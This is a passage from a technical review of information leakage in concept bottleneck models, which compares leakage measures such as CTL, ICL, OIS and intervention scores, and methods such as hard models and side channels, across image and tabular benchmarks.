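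Replacing probabilities with vectors can improve task accuracy only modestly when the concept list is already long. In Park's experiments, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.6% on CUB, from 69.6% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.3% to 42.4% on CIFAR-100. The difference matters more when concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing up to 90% of the CUB concepts hardly changed the task accuracy of concept embedding models.

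Their own experiments help explain this. When they plotted the vectors for a single concept, the points clustered by task label. Models whose vectors each carried more information about the task had higher task accuracy. Concept accuracy was not related to task accuracy or to the amount of task information in the vectors. These models therefore seem to get much of their task accuracy from information in the vectors other than the concepts.

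A higher λ reduced the leaked information in the probabilities, as it does in ordinary concept bottleneck models, but it also made each vector more informative about the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors. They couldn't subtract the information that the true labels share with each other, because estimates for vectors and for single labels aren't comparable. If two concepts usually occur together, a vector that learns its own concept better will also predict the other one better, and that part of the increase is harmless. This explanation doesn't apply to the version of dSprites without correlated concepts.

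Developers often train concept embedding models with random interventions so that the models respond better to correction. For each concept, training replaces p with the true label at a chosen probability. The label predictor then receives the vector that matches this label, which Parisini and colleagues call the aligned vector. For a bird without black wings, this is v⁻. Training can then reduce the label loss by putting more species information into aligned vectors than into unaligned ones.

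They call this effect alignment leakage, and measure it as the difference in task information between aligned and unaligned vectors. They found it on the tabular data and CUB, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K. On the first two, it was stronger with a high λ and frequent training interventions. Where it occurs, correcting a concept also gives the label predictor a vector with more information about the task, so a rise in accuracy after the correction is weak evidence that the model uses the concept's meaning.

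### Scores from vision-language models

Annotating every image with concepts is expensive, so many newer models take their scores from a vision-language model. The most common is CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to convert images and phrases into comparable vectors. An image's score for "yellow belly" is the similarity between its vector and the phrase's vector. The label-free concept bottleneck model trains a linear layer to reproduce these similarities from an image network's features, then trains a sparse linear label predictor on the layer's outputs.

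These similarities carry class information for three reasons. Each is a projection of the image's vector onto the direction of a phrase, so many of them together can locate the image, just as distances from random hyperplanes can. Captions often name the object in the picture, so training on them tends to place images of the same kind close together in CLIP's embedding space. A similarity is also a graded number even when the phrase is unrelated to the image, so photographs of crows and gulls may have slightly but consistently different similarities to "loud music".

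If the layer that computes the concepts and the label predictor are both linear, the concepts may not restrict the model at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two layers as matrices W_c and W_f applied to the image features h(x):

W_f W_c h(x) = W h(x), where W = W_f W_c.

The two matrices combine into a single matrix, W. If there are at least as many independent concepts as features, and there is no limit on the weights, W can be any matrix, so the model can match any linear classifier trained directly on the features. Tapli and colleagues demonstrated this on a 100-class version of ImageNet, a labelled photo dataset, where linear models reached over 85% accuracy with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts.

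One proposal is to make the concept predictor nonlinear by adding a hidden layer, on the argument that this forces predictions to depend on the concepts. The hidden layer does stop the concept predictor's matrix from merging with the label predictor's, but a nonlinear concept predictor can still put information unrelated to the concepts into its scores. This happened in the digit-parity experiment, whose networks had two hidden layers.

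Schmalwasser and colleagues compared named and random concepts on CIFAR-100. As they added more random concepts, accuracy rose towards that of the unrestricted network. Several established methods that use named concepts were only marginally more accurate than a model using the same number of random concepts.

In the shuffled-label test on CIFAR-100, the label-free model was about as accurate with shuffled concept information as with correct information. Park had to switch off the step that discards concepts the model can't predict well, because a normally built label-free model would have discarded all of them. The result therefore shows how much class information the scores can carry when the model has no valid concept information to learn from.

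Park also withheld concept information instead of scrambling it. When only 3% of it was left, the label-free model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 64.8% to 62.3%, while the accuracy of a model that passes only zeros and ones fell from 62.0% to 57.6%. Both models still had some correct information, so part of their accuracy may come from concepts they had learned properly, but the label-free model depended less on the withheld information.

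In a further test, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects, each belonging to one of 36 classes determined by its shape, colour and texture. They trained concept predictors on labels from different sources and passed the scores either to a trained label predictor or to a fixed rule that gives the correct class when given the true concepts.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained label predictor | Fixed rule |
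|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but on visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random errors did little harm because they averaged out. Systematic errors gave scores that no longer matched their concept names, but a trained label predictor could still identify almost every object because it learns what the scores respond to, whatever they are called. With Grounding DINO, the fixed rule was barely better than chance (about 3%). The detector rarely recognised the concepts in these artificial images, and its labels probably reached 85% concept accuracy only because most concepts are absent from most images. The true labels determine the class in this experiment, so I(y; ĉ | c) is zero and none of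 the methods leaks in that sense.

### Limiting the number of concepts

If hundreds of scores can reconstruct the image features, using only a few for each decision should help. *VLG-CBM* measures how many are used with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the label predictor. With 200 classes and 1,000 nonzero weights, the NEC is 5. The paper compares a layer of untrained random concepts with the label-free model and with its own model, also called VLG-CBM. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5, followed by the average accuracy over NECs from 5 to 30.

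| Dataset and image network | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% / 77.5% | 84.1% / 85.4% | 88.6% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% / 47.2% | 56.5% / 62.2% | 65.7% / 66.5% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% / 39.6% | 52.9% / 62.2% | 59.7% / 62.7% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% / 62.0% | 60.3% / 67.9% | 73.2% / 74.0% |

Random concepts lose much of their accuracy at an NEC of 5, while VLG-CBM loses almost none. Accuracy under a strict limit therefore separates named concepts from random ones much better than accuracy without a limit. But random concepts still score far above chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The limit applies to each class separately, so the label predictor can use the five most useful of 1,024 random concepts for one class and a different five for the next.

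Limiting the total number of concepts is much stricter than limiting the number used for each class. One method in the comparison connects every concept to every class, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with only five concepts in total. It reached 14.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, about half that of the random concepts.

The ImageNet rows show the effect of the image network. Both use 4,096 random concepts, but accuracy at an NEC of 5 was 41.5% with a network that had learned the ImageNet classes and 18.0% with CLIP. A network trained on the task labels already groups its features by class, so even the scores for random concepts reflect that grouping. Freezing such a network and training the concept predictor separately therefore doesn't keep task-label information out of the scores. This may also help explain why five random concepts per species worked so well on CUB with one image network and much less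 well with CLIP.

A low NEC also doesn't show whether the concept labels themselves encode the class. VLG-CBM labels an image by prompting a language model for phrases that describe the image's class, then using Grounding DINO to search the image for only those phrases. Suppose the language model lists "hooked beak" for hawks but not for parrots. The "hooked beak" label will then be 0 for every parrot, even though parrots have hooked beaks. If a phrase is listed for only one class, a concept predictor can learn to predict the label by recognising the class instead of the feature the phrase describes.

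*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a source of leakage. VLG-CBM's high accuracy at an NEC of 5 may therefore come partly from scores that directly indicate the class. The paper's method instead asks a multimodal language model whether a concept is present in images selected from many classes, without restricting the concept to a class in advance. It also balances the classes among the selected images, so that a concept's label is less likely to act as a proxy for a class.

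### Do separate models learn the same code?

Joint models could encode missing information in many ways, so exchanging concept predictors between them during training might disrupt the codes if each model used a different one. However, informal experiments on CUB with per-image labels suggest that the codes can be quite similar. Two joint models started from the same pretrained image network but with different random values in their concept layers. From early in training, one model's label predictor worked well on the other's concept scores, and exchanging the scores at random barely affected accuracy.

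The similarity probably comes from the pretrained network, whose features make some differences between species easier to amplify than others. Models trained from scratch did not share their codes this way, but they were also much less accurate, so the comparison is less clear. Large differences in λ also made the codes less compatible. Even similar models had codes different enough that a small network could classify, with 82% to 98% accuracy, which of two models had produced a set of scores.

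A label predictor from sequential training was more accurate with joint models' scores than with the scores it was trained on, so using the extra information didn't always require training on it. The joint models may, for example, have raised the score for "black wings" when they recognised a black-winged species, even if the wings were hard to see. This would add information about the species, and a higher score would still indicate black wings. Joint training also tended to change scores most for concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present, whose labels carry little information. The strength of this pattern varied between models.

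## How is the extra information measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Computing I(y; ĉ | c) exactly requires the true probability of every combination of task label, scores and concept labels. Researchers have only a few thousand examples, and on CUB each photograph has 112 scores. They therefore either train classifiers to estimate the quantity or replace it with something easier to compute. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

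### Surplus accuracy

The simplest measure is the surplus accuracy that Kalampalikis and colleagues use,

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0),

where ACC_optimal is the best accuracy possible from the true concept labels. For the standard model with soft scores on PartImageNet, Λ is about 59 percentage points.

The optimum is usually unknown, so one has to substitute the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true labels. If that classifier is too simple for the task, its accuracy falls short of the optimum, and Λ includes the shortfall as leakage. On CUB's voted labels the optimum is 100%, so Λ is zero for every model. Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, which can exceed the optimum even when the scores of the named concepts carry no extra information.

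### Two classifiers and a difference in log loss

Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(y; ĉ | c) itself. They train one classifier to predict the task label from the concept labels, and another to predict it from the concept labels and the scores together. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses on N test examples:

(1/N) Σ −log p(yᵢ | cᵢ) − (1/N) Σ −log p(yᵢ | ĉᵢ, cᵢ).

For example, if the correct answer always gets a probability of 0.5 without the scores and 0.8 with them, the estimate is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits.

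The estimate is only as good as the classifiers. With enough test data, a classifier's log loss equals the true conditional entropy plus an excess, which grows as its probabilities move away from the true ones. Therefore

estimate = I(y; ĉ | c) + E(labels only) − E(labels and scores),

where E is each classifier's excess loss. A poor labels-only classifier makes leakage look too large. A poor classifier on labels and scores makes it look too small, and can even make the estimate negative, which true leakage can't be. That classifier has twice as many inputs, so it can overfit more easily. Overconfident probabilities also add to the excess loss. To reduce this problem, Makonnen and colleagues divide each classifier's logits by a constant, which makes the probabilities more realistic without changing the predicted class.

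They tested the estimate on their artificial data, where only the first b input features affect the concept labels and the rest leak into the scores. Raising b leaves fewer features to leak, so the estimate should fall. The tests used 500 to 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts and two noise levels. For each combination of these settings, they tried 30 values of b and ran each value five times.

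The estimate fell as b rose in nearly all combinations, but how steadily depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which builds decision trees that correct the errors of earlier trees, gave the clearest trend and few negative estimates. A neural network with one hidden layer worked reasonably well at low noise but became erratic at high noise. Random forests, which average many separately grown trees, often gave negative estimates, and in noisy or small datasets their estimates barely changed with b.

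This shows that the estimate can move in the right direction. Makonnen and colleagues did not calculate the true leakage in their data, so the result doesn't show that an estimate of 0.3 bits means 0.3 bits of leakage. They also constructed the scores with a formula, but in a preliminary experiment with jointly trained models, the estimate fell as λ rose, as expected with a heavier concept loss.

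An estimate in bits is hard to judge without knowing how much information could have leaked. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing it by I(y; x | c), the most information about the task that any scores could add to the concept labels. The ratio would lie between 0 and 1, but estimating it requires a third classifier, trained on the inputs and the concept labels. With photographs, that classifier might extract less information about the task than the concept scores provide, and the estimated ratio could exceed 1. If the labels are complete, so that the inputs add no information about the task, the ratio is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined.

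A single number also can't show which examples are affected. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses this with a decision tree trained on the true concept labels. Each leaf of the tree contains examples that the labels can't usefully separate any further. The method then lets soft scores split the leaves, and measures leakage by how much a split reduces the entropy of the task label:

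H(y in the leaf) − [share₁ · H(y in part 1) + share₂ · H(y in part 2)].

Suppose a leaf contains 50 cats and 50 dogs, and a threshold on the "fur" score splits it into one group of 45 cats and 5 dogs and another of 5 cats and 45 dogs. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the score leaks about 0.53 bits in this leaf. The minimum leaf size stays the same, so a new split can't come from allowing smaller leaves. But each split uses only one score, so it may not reduce the entropy even when two scores together would separate the cats from the dogs perfectly.

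### One concept at a time

Parisini and colleagues avoid modelling all the scores at once. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much each concept's score and label reveal about the task:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is averaged over concepts, and interconcept leakage (ICL) is averaged over pairs of concepts. Both measures need only concept labels, task labels and the model's concept scores. The values for individual concepts show which scores carry the most extra information.

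But CTL is a difference between two mutual informations, so it measures only a net amount. A score that adds information but loses some information about its own concept can have a CTL of zero. In the earlier example of four bird species that differ in belly colour and beak shape, suppose only belly colour is labelled, so the label gives 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the species. Suppose also that the belly score takes four values, each indicating a belly colour and a beak shape, and that its errors about the two are independent.

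| Score correct about belly / beak | I(y; ĉ) − I(y; c) | CTL | I(y; ĉ &#124; c) | Surplus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.14 | 0.28 bits | 30 points |
| 80% / 80% | −0.44 bits | 0 | 0.28 bits | 14 points |
| 50% / 100% | 0 bits | 0 | 1 bit | 0 points |

An 80% accurate indication of a fair yes-or-no fact carries 0.28 bits. In the middle row, the score carries 0.28 bits about the belly and 0.28 about the beak, or 0.56 in total, compared with 1 bit from the label. The difference is −0.44, which CTL rounds up to zero, so it misses the leak. Someone who already knew the belly colour would still learn 0.28 bits from the score. Surplus accuracy detects this leak, since the score identifies 64% of birds and the label only 50%. CTL also misses the leak in the last row, which is the earlier case where no photograph shows the belly.

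CTL can also be positive when I(y; ĉ | c) is zero, as with CUB's voted labels. One yes-or-no label reveals at most 1 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify a species, or 0.13 after dividing by H(y), so a single soft score that identified every species would have a CTL of at least 0.87. CTL measures whether a score carries more information than its own label. That is a reasonable test of an explanation, but it doesn't show why soft scores outperform a full set of labels.

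ICL divides by entropies, which keeps the result between 0 and 1 for variables with a limited set of values. But a soft score is continuous, and the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units and can be negative. ICL therefore depends partly on how the software estimates entropy. CTL doesn't have this problem because it divides only by the entropy of the task label.

### Information in combinations of scores

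Averaging over concepts can also hide leakage completely. Suppose half the photographs in a set show cats and half show dogs. The concepts are "collar" and "grass", each present in half of the photographs, independently of each other and of the animal. The concept predictor always gets both right. Its scores are either confident (0.9 or 0.1) or less confident (0.7 or 0.3).

| Animal | Possible pairs of confidence levels (collar, grass) |
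|---|---|
| Cat | both confident, or both hesitant |
| Dog | confident and hesitant, or hesitant and confident |

If each pair is equally common for its animal, the collar score is confident for half of the cats and half of the dogs. Alone, it gives no information about the animal, and neither does the grass score, so CTL is zero. The two scores are also independent of each other, so ICL is zero. But comparing their confidence levels identifies every animal. The concept labels give no information about the animal, so I(y; ĉ | c) is 1 bit, the maximum, and surplus accuracy is 50 points.

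Real models are unlikely to hide information this perfectly. Still, label predictors routinely combine scores, and the geometric account of soft scores depends on this. A small amount of extra information per concept could therefore add up to a lot across concepts or mostly overlap between them, and the average CTL would be the same in both cases.

### Nearest neighbours in high dimensions

One might instead compute the mutual information between the task label and all the scores together. Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. It finds each example's three nearest neighbours in the combined space of both variables, then counts how many other examples are at least as close in one variable alone. When the count is high, examples that are close in one variable are often far apart in the other,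 so the estimated information is low.

The method assumes that an example's nearest neighbours really are near it, so that the probability density hardly changes between them. In high dimensions, they aren't. Take about 5,800 points, the size of CUB's test set, spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains three points on average needs these sides:

| Dimensions | Side of the smaller cube |
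|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.62 |
| 112 | 0.93 |

The neighbours have almost identical values when there is only one score, but with 112 scores they can differ by nearly the full range of every score, so the estimate can't capture a pattern such as a gap of 0.09 between two probabilities. Real scores are correlated and fill fewer than 112 dimensions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

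The bias changes with the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a single label from an estimate for a 16-number vector would partly measure the difference in dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore don't compute CTL for the vectors of concept embedding models. They report the average of I(v; y)/H(y) and compare it between models with vectors of the same length. This can show that one model's vectors carry more task information than another's, but it can't separate leaked information from information the concept itself gives about the task.

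CTL avoids high dimensions but ignores combinations. The two-classifier estimate includes combinations, but it depends on how well the classifiers find them.

### Impurity scores

Before CTL and ICL, the main published measures were two impurity scores that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2023. The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts. For every ordered pair, a small neural network learns to predict concept j's label from concept i's score, and its AUC goes into a matrix π(ĉ, c). Other networks do the same from the true labels, which gives π(c, c). With k concepts, the score is

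OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. On CUB, this takes 12,432 networks for the scores alone.

OIS ignores the task label, so it can't detect a score that reveals the species without revealing other concepts. Because it squares differences, OIS also counts any difference as impurity, including random variation from training the networks and cases where a score reveals less about another concept than the concept label does. If every AUC for a different concept were off by 0.05, OIS would be about 0.1 even without leakage.

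The niche impurity score (NIS) measures how well a group of scores predicts a concept outside the group. It can therefore detect some combinations that pairwise measures miss, though again it measures only information about concepts, not about the task.

Parisini and colleagues compared these scores with their own, CTL and ICL, on hard models, which should have little or no leakage. CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset, whether or not the concepts were correlated. OIS was always above zero, and about as high as for soft models with substantial leakage. NIS was high for every model and tended to fall as leakage rose.

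This is good evidence against using OIS or NIS to decide whether a model leaks. It is weaker evidence in favor of CTL and ICL, because a measure that misses leakage also gives zero for a hard model. Parisini and colleagues also treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, but thresholded predictions can carry task information through their errors, as they seem to do with CUB's per-image labels.

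### Replacing every concept with its true value

A different kind of measure tests what the label predictor does with the extra information. If it relies on hidden differences between scores, replacing all the scores with true values should hurt it. Parisini and colleagues define the intervention score as

S_int = A_ref − A_true.

A_true is the model's accuracy when every concept is set to its true value, and A_ref is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained separately on true concept labels. Subtracting A_true from A_ref avoids attributing errors to leakage that the separately trained predictor would also make.

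The score can show large differences between models with similar accuracy. Parisini and colleagues selected three pairs of models to demonstrate this.

| Dataset | Models compared | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | probabilities / logits, both λ = 5 | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0 / 30.1 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 / λ = 0.5 | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0 / 13.9 |
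| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 / λ = 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 67.4 |

CTL and ICL together identified the leakier model in all three pairs. OIS varied so much between repeated evaluations of the same model that it couldn't distinguish the two models in each pair.

Parisini and colleagues treat a poor intervention result as proof of leakage and a good one as inconclusive. The collar-and-grass example shows how a leaky model can get a good result. After correction, both concepts are always 0 or 1, so they look like confident predictions, and the label predictor predicts "cat" every time. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but a label predictor trained on the true labels also gets 50%, so S_int is zero. Concept embedding models can also have an S_int of zero while their vectors carry a lot of task information, because a correction doesn't remove that information.

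A poor result also does not seem enough to prove leakage. A label predictor trained on scores between 0.2 and 0.8 may respond badly to exact zeros and ones simply because it has never received them. For logits, the result also depends on which numbers stand for "present" and "absent".

Even so, S_int is the main standard for judging the other measures. Parisini and colleagues trained at least 60 models per dataset, using probabilities or logits and a wide range of λ values, and calculated each leakage measure's correlation with S_int.

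| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tabular, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
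| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlations range from 0.49 to 0.84 and are statistically significant on every dataset. Squaring them shows that a straight-line relationship with CTL accounts for 24% to 71% of the variation in S_int. The lowest correlation is on HAM10K, the medical dataset. CTL outperforms OIS throughout, but OIS has a slightly higher correlation than ICL in three of the eight rows. This contradicts Parisini and colleagues' claim that both of their scores outperform OIS throughout.

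λ may explain part of these correlations. A low λ increases leakage and also makes models respond worse to correction, so any measure that tracked λ would correlate with S_int. Comparing models trained with the same λ would be a stricter test. The tabular pair above is one such test, and CTL and ICL passed it.

### Benchmark results from 2026

Alshami and colleagues used CTL to compare six kinds of concept bottleneck model on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, a dataset of 20 object classes with 89 labelled parts. The three hard kinds, which pass only zeros and ones to the label predictor, had almost no leakage on any dataset. The three soft kinds had more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where many classes share the same coarse parts. On PartImageNet, the hard models identified only 9–10% of classes, compared with 71–75% for the soft ones.

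They also trained each kind of model with four concept-loss weights between 0.001 and 1. Leakage in the soft models fell steadily as the weight rose on PartImageNet, but hardly changed on CUB. That may be because CTL on CUB mostly reflects something other than a hidden code for missing concepts, since the voted labels already identify every species.

The same benchmark introduces a purity score, meant to show whether each concept label matches one predicted concept better than any other. The distance between a label c and a prediction ĉ is H(c | ĉ) + H(ĉ | c), and their agreement is 1/(1 + distance). Purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement, averaged over concepts. Hard models scored higher than soft ones, and all models scored lower on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB.

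But purity depends on how common the concepts are. Suppose a model predicts every concept perfectly, and the concepts are independent and equally common. If each concept is present in half of the images, purity is 0.67, measuring entropy in bits. If each is present in 1%, purity is 0.14, because two labels that are nearly always 0 usually agree. Aeroplane engines appear in about 1% of PartImageNet's training images, so some of the difference in purity between datasets may come from how common their concepts are rather than from mixed-up concepts.

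Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of model that sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. The 12 concepts describe body parts, and some foot shapes in the test images have no corresponding concept. The models were a standard concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model, the probabilistic concept bottleneck model of 2023, and an energy-based model, which learns to score how well an image, its concepts and its task label fit together.

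They also ran a control for interventions. Replacing scores with true values corrects mistakes but also removes hidden information, so accuracy can rise overall even if losing that information lowers it. They therefore also replaced the scores with the model's own thresholded predictions, which removes the hidden information without correcting any mistakes.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change, own thresholded predictions | Accuracy change, true values |
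|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points | +27.7 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points | +9.3 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points | −6.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points | +3.5 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run. The accuracy changes apply only to the robots selected for correction and are averages over different limits on how many concepts to replace. For the concept embedding model, the control shows that replacing scores in itself lowers accuracy by 18 points. A test using only true values would hide this loss, because correcting the model's mistakes raises accuracy by more than that.

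The standard model has a positive CTL, but rounding its scores didn't change its accuracy. Its label predictor therefore didn't depend on how far the scores were from 0.5. CTL and I(y; ĉ | c) both measure information available in the scores, but a label predictor may not use all of it.

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either score, but this doesn't show that it relies on its concepts, because it predicts the robot's type directly from its encoding of the image until someone corrects a concept. Its concept scores can be free of extra information because the label prediction doesn't pass through them. The 6-point loss in the control has the same cause, since replacing any concept, even with the model's own answer, makes the model switch to predicting from the concepts. In other models, a side channel can similarly carry the information that the task needs while the CTL of the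 named concepts stays near zero.

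## Can the extra information be removed without losing accuracy?

The answer depends mainly on whether the concept labels are complete. If they are, a model given the exact probability of every combination of concepts can predict the task as well as one that uses the whole input. If they are incomplete, leakage can raise accuracy above what the labels alone allow. Removing it then lowers accuracy unless the model gets the missing information another way, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga argues for keeping some leakage.

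### Averaging over yes-or-no concepts

The hard model of Havasi and colleagues trains its two stages separately, and its label predictor f learns only from true concept labels. To classify a new input, the model averages over the possible concept vectors:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) f(y | c).

With 112 concepts there are about 5 × 10³³ possible vectors, so the model samples 200 of them using its predicted probabilities and averages the label predictor's outputs.

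The result still depends on the graded scores, so it reflects uncertainty about the concepts. But the label predictor is never trained on those scores, so it can't learn to use extra information encoded in them. Suppose the concept predictor scores "fur" 0.95 and "tail" 0.93 for every cat, and the reverse for every dog. The averaged outputs for cats and dogs can then differ by at most 0.02. Training hasn't linked that difference to cats, so it is as likely to favour the wrong animal as the right one.

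Drawing each concept separately can produce impossible combinations, such as a patient with both mild and severe hypotension. Havasi and colleagues therefore also built an autoregressive version, which predicts each concept from the input and the concepts already drawn:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) · …

Once a draw includes mild hypotension, the model can give severe hypotension a probability of zero.

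### The hospital and bird experiments

Havasi and colleagues compared these models on hospital records and on CUB with voted labels. The hospital data cover 17,289 patients at 796,250 time points, with 13 measurements at each. The records had no concept annotations, so the researchers constructed the 22 concepts themselves. The concept lists for both datasets are complete.

| Model | Hospital, all concepts right | Hospital, warning score | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, species |
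|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

In this paper, "concept accuracy" means the share of examples for which every concept is correct, a much stricter measure than the usual average over concepts. Koh and colleagues' 3.4% error on the birds uses the usual average, and it amounts to about four wrong concepts per photograph. If half of the photographs had no errors, the other half would have about eight each.

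The hospital comparison is the better controlled of the two because all its models used the same kind of label predictor, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. The hard model scored one point lower than the sequential soft model, although their concept predictors were equally accurate. The autoregressive model slightly outperformed every soft model. So when the concept list is complete, a model can do without soft inputs to the label predictor without losing accuracy.

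In the bird experiments, the soft models used a linear label predictor, while the hard models used a network with a hidden layer of 200 units. Training lasted 60 epochs (passes through the training data) for the soft models, 150 for the hard model and 200 for the autoregressive hard model. The soft independent model and the hard model train their concept predictors on exactly the same loss, without task labels, yet the soft model got every concept right for 48% of birds and the hard model for 68%. Leakage can't explain that gap. Longer training probably does, and it may also explain part of the 5.6-point gap in species accuracy between the hard model and the sequential soft one.

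The autoregressive model got all the concepts right about as often as it got the species right. Each species has its own pattern of voted labels, so the concept predictor may work largely by identifying the species. The first few concepts would narrow down the species, and the remaining concepts would follow from it.

Havasi and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with true ones, one group at a time. The sequential and joint soft models quickly became less accurate and still made mistakes when every concept was correct. The hard models improved, and the autoregressive one did best on both datasets. But the soft independent model improved too, even though it passes graded scores to its label predictor. Training the label predictor on true labels seems to matter more here than restricting its inputs to zeros and ones.

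Corrections take more work in the autoregressive model, because correcting a concept should also change the concepts that came before it. The model holds the corrected value fixed, samples the other concepts, and weights each sample by the probability of the corrected value in that sample. If someone corrects the belly to yellow, samples that resemble yellow-bellied birds count for more.

Based on the published times, the autoregressive model also took about seven times as long to train as the soft models on the hospital data and five times as long on the birds. Makonnen and colleagues describe the stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, which samples all the concepts together, as a way to avoid this slow structure.

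### What incomplete lists cost

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a fairer comparison for incomplete concept lists. Its hard and sequential models share a concept predictor and use the same kind of label predictor, a network designed to yield logical rules. The digit task uses 18 concepts for features such as thickness and slant, the bird task keeps 45 of the 112 voted concepts, and the intensive-care task is to predict survival from 18 concepts for organ failure.

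| Task | Hard | Sequential | Joint, λ = 0.1 | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 46.3% | 52.3% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Birds | 56.1% | 65.2% | 72.3% | 84.4% |
| Intensive care | 82.7% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 92.7% |

Models that passed on only thresholded predictions were less accurate than sequentially trained models, by 6 points on the digits, 9 on the birds and less than 1 in intensive care. On the digits, they were 52 points less accurate than the jointly trained model. Concepts such as "medium length" give little information about which digit an image shows, so the joint model must have got most of its accuracy from other information in the scores.

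### A side channel for the missing information

For incomplete lists, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of yes-or-no units z that have no names or labels. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log Σ_z p(z | x) f(y | c, z).

The label predictor receives the true concepts c during training, so the label loss does not train the named concept scores to encode extra information. Only z can supply information missing from the concept labels. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a free unit to their majority task, the label predictor instead received the named units' soft scores, and those units still carried information about the missing concept.

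A small additional network estimates z from the concepts alone. This lets a person switch off the side channel and get a prediction that uses only the named concepts.

Havasi and colleagues trained models on growing subsets of the concepts, with 20 side-channel units for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. The models were as accurate as a soft joint model with the channel on, and as accurate as a hard model without a channel when it was off. They conclude that the side channel carries exactly the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy doesn't establish this, because two models can be equally accurate using different information. But it does show that a model can make up for missing concepts without leaking information through its named scores.

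In the experiments, correcting concepts worked as well with a side channel as with the full concept list, except for birds with only one or two concept groups, where corrections helped less. Koh and colleagues had feared that the model would ignore the named concepts, which it could do because the channel has more than enough room to give every bird species its own code.

The side channel separates the unexplained information so that people can see how much the model relies on it, but doesn't explain it. Kalampalikis and colleagues penalise reliance on their side channel so that the concepts take priority, and they remove links between concepts and classes that an expert considers unrelated. In their clothing data, "tops" is the only garment concept linked to the T-shirt, pullover and shirt classes. Removing the other links stops unrelated concepts from passing extra information to these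 classes. But a soft score for "tops" could still differ slightly between T-shirts and shirts, and the permitted links would pass that difference on.

### Does thresholding end leakage?

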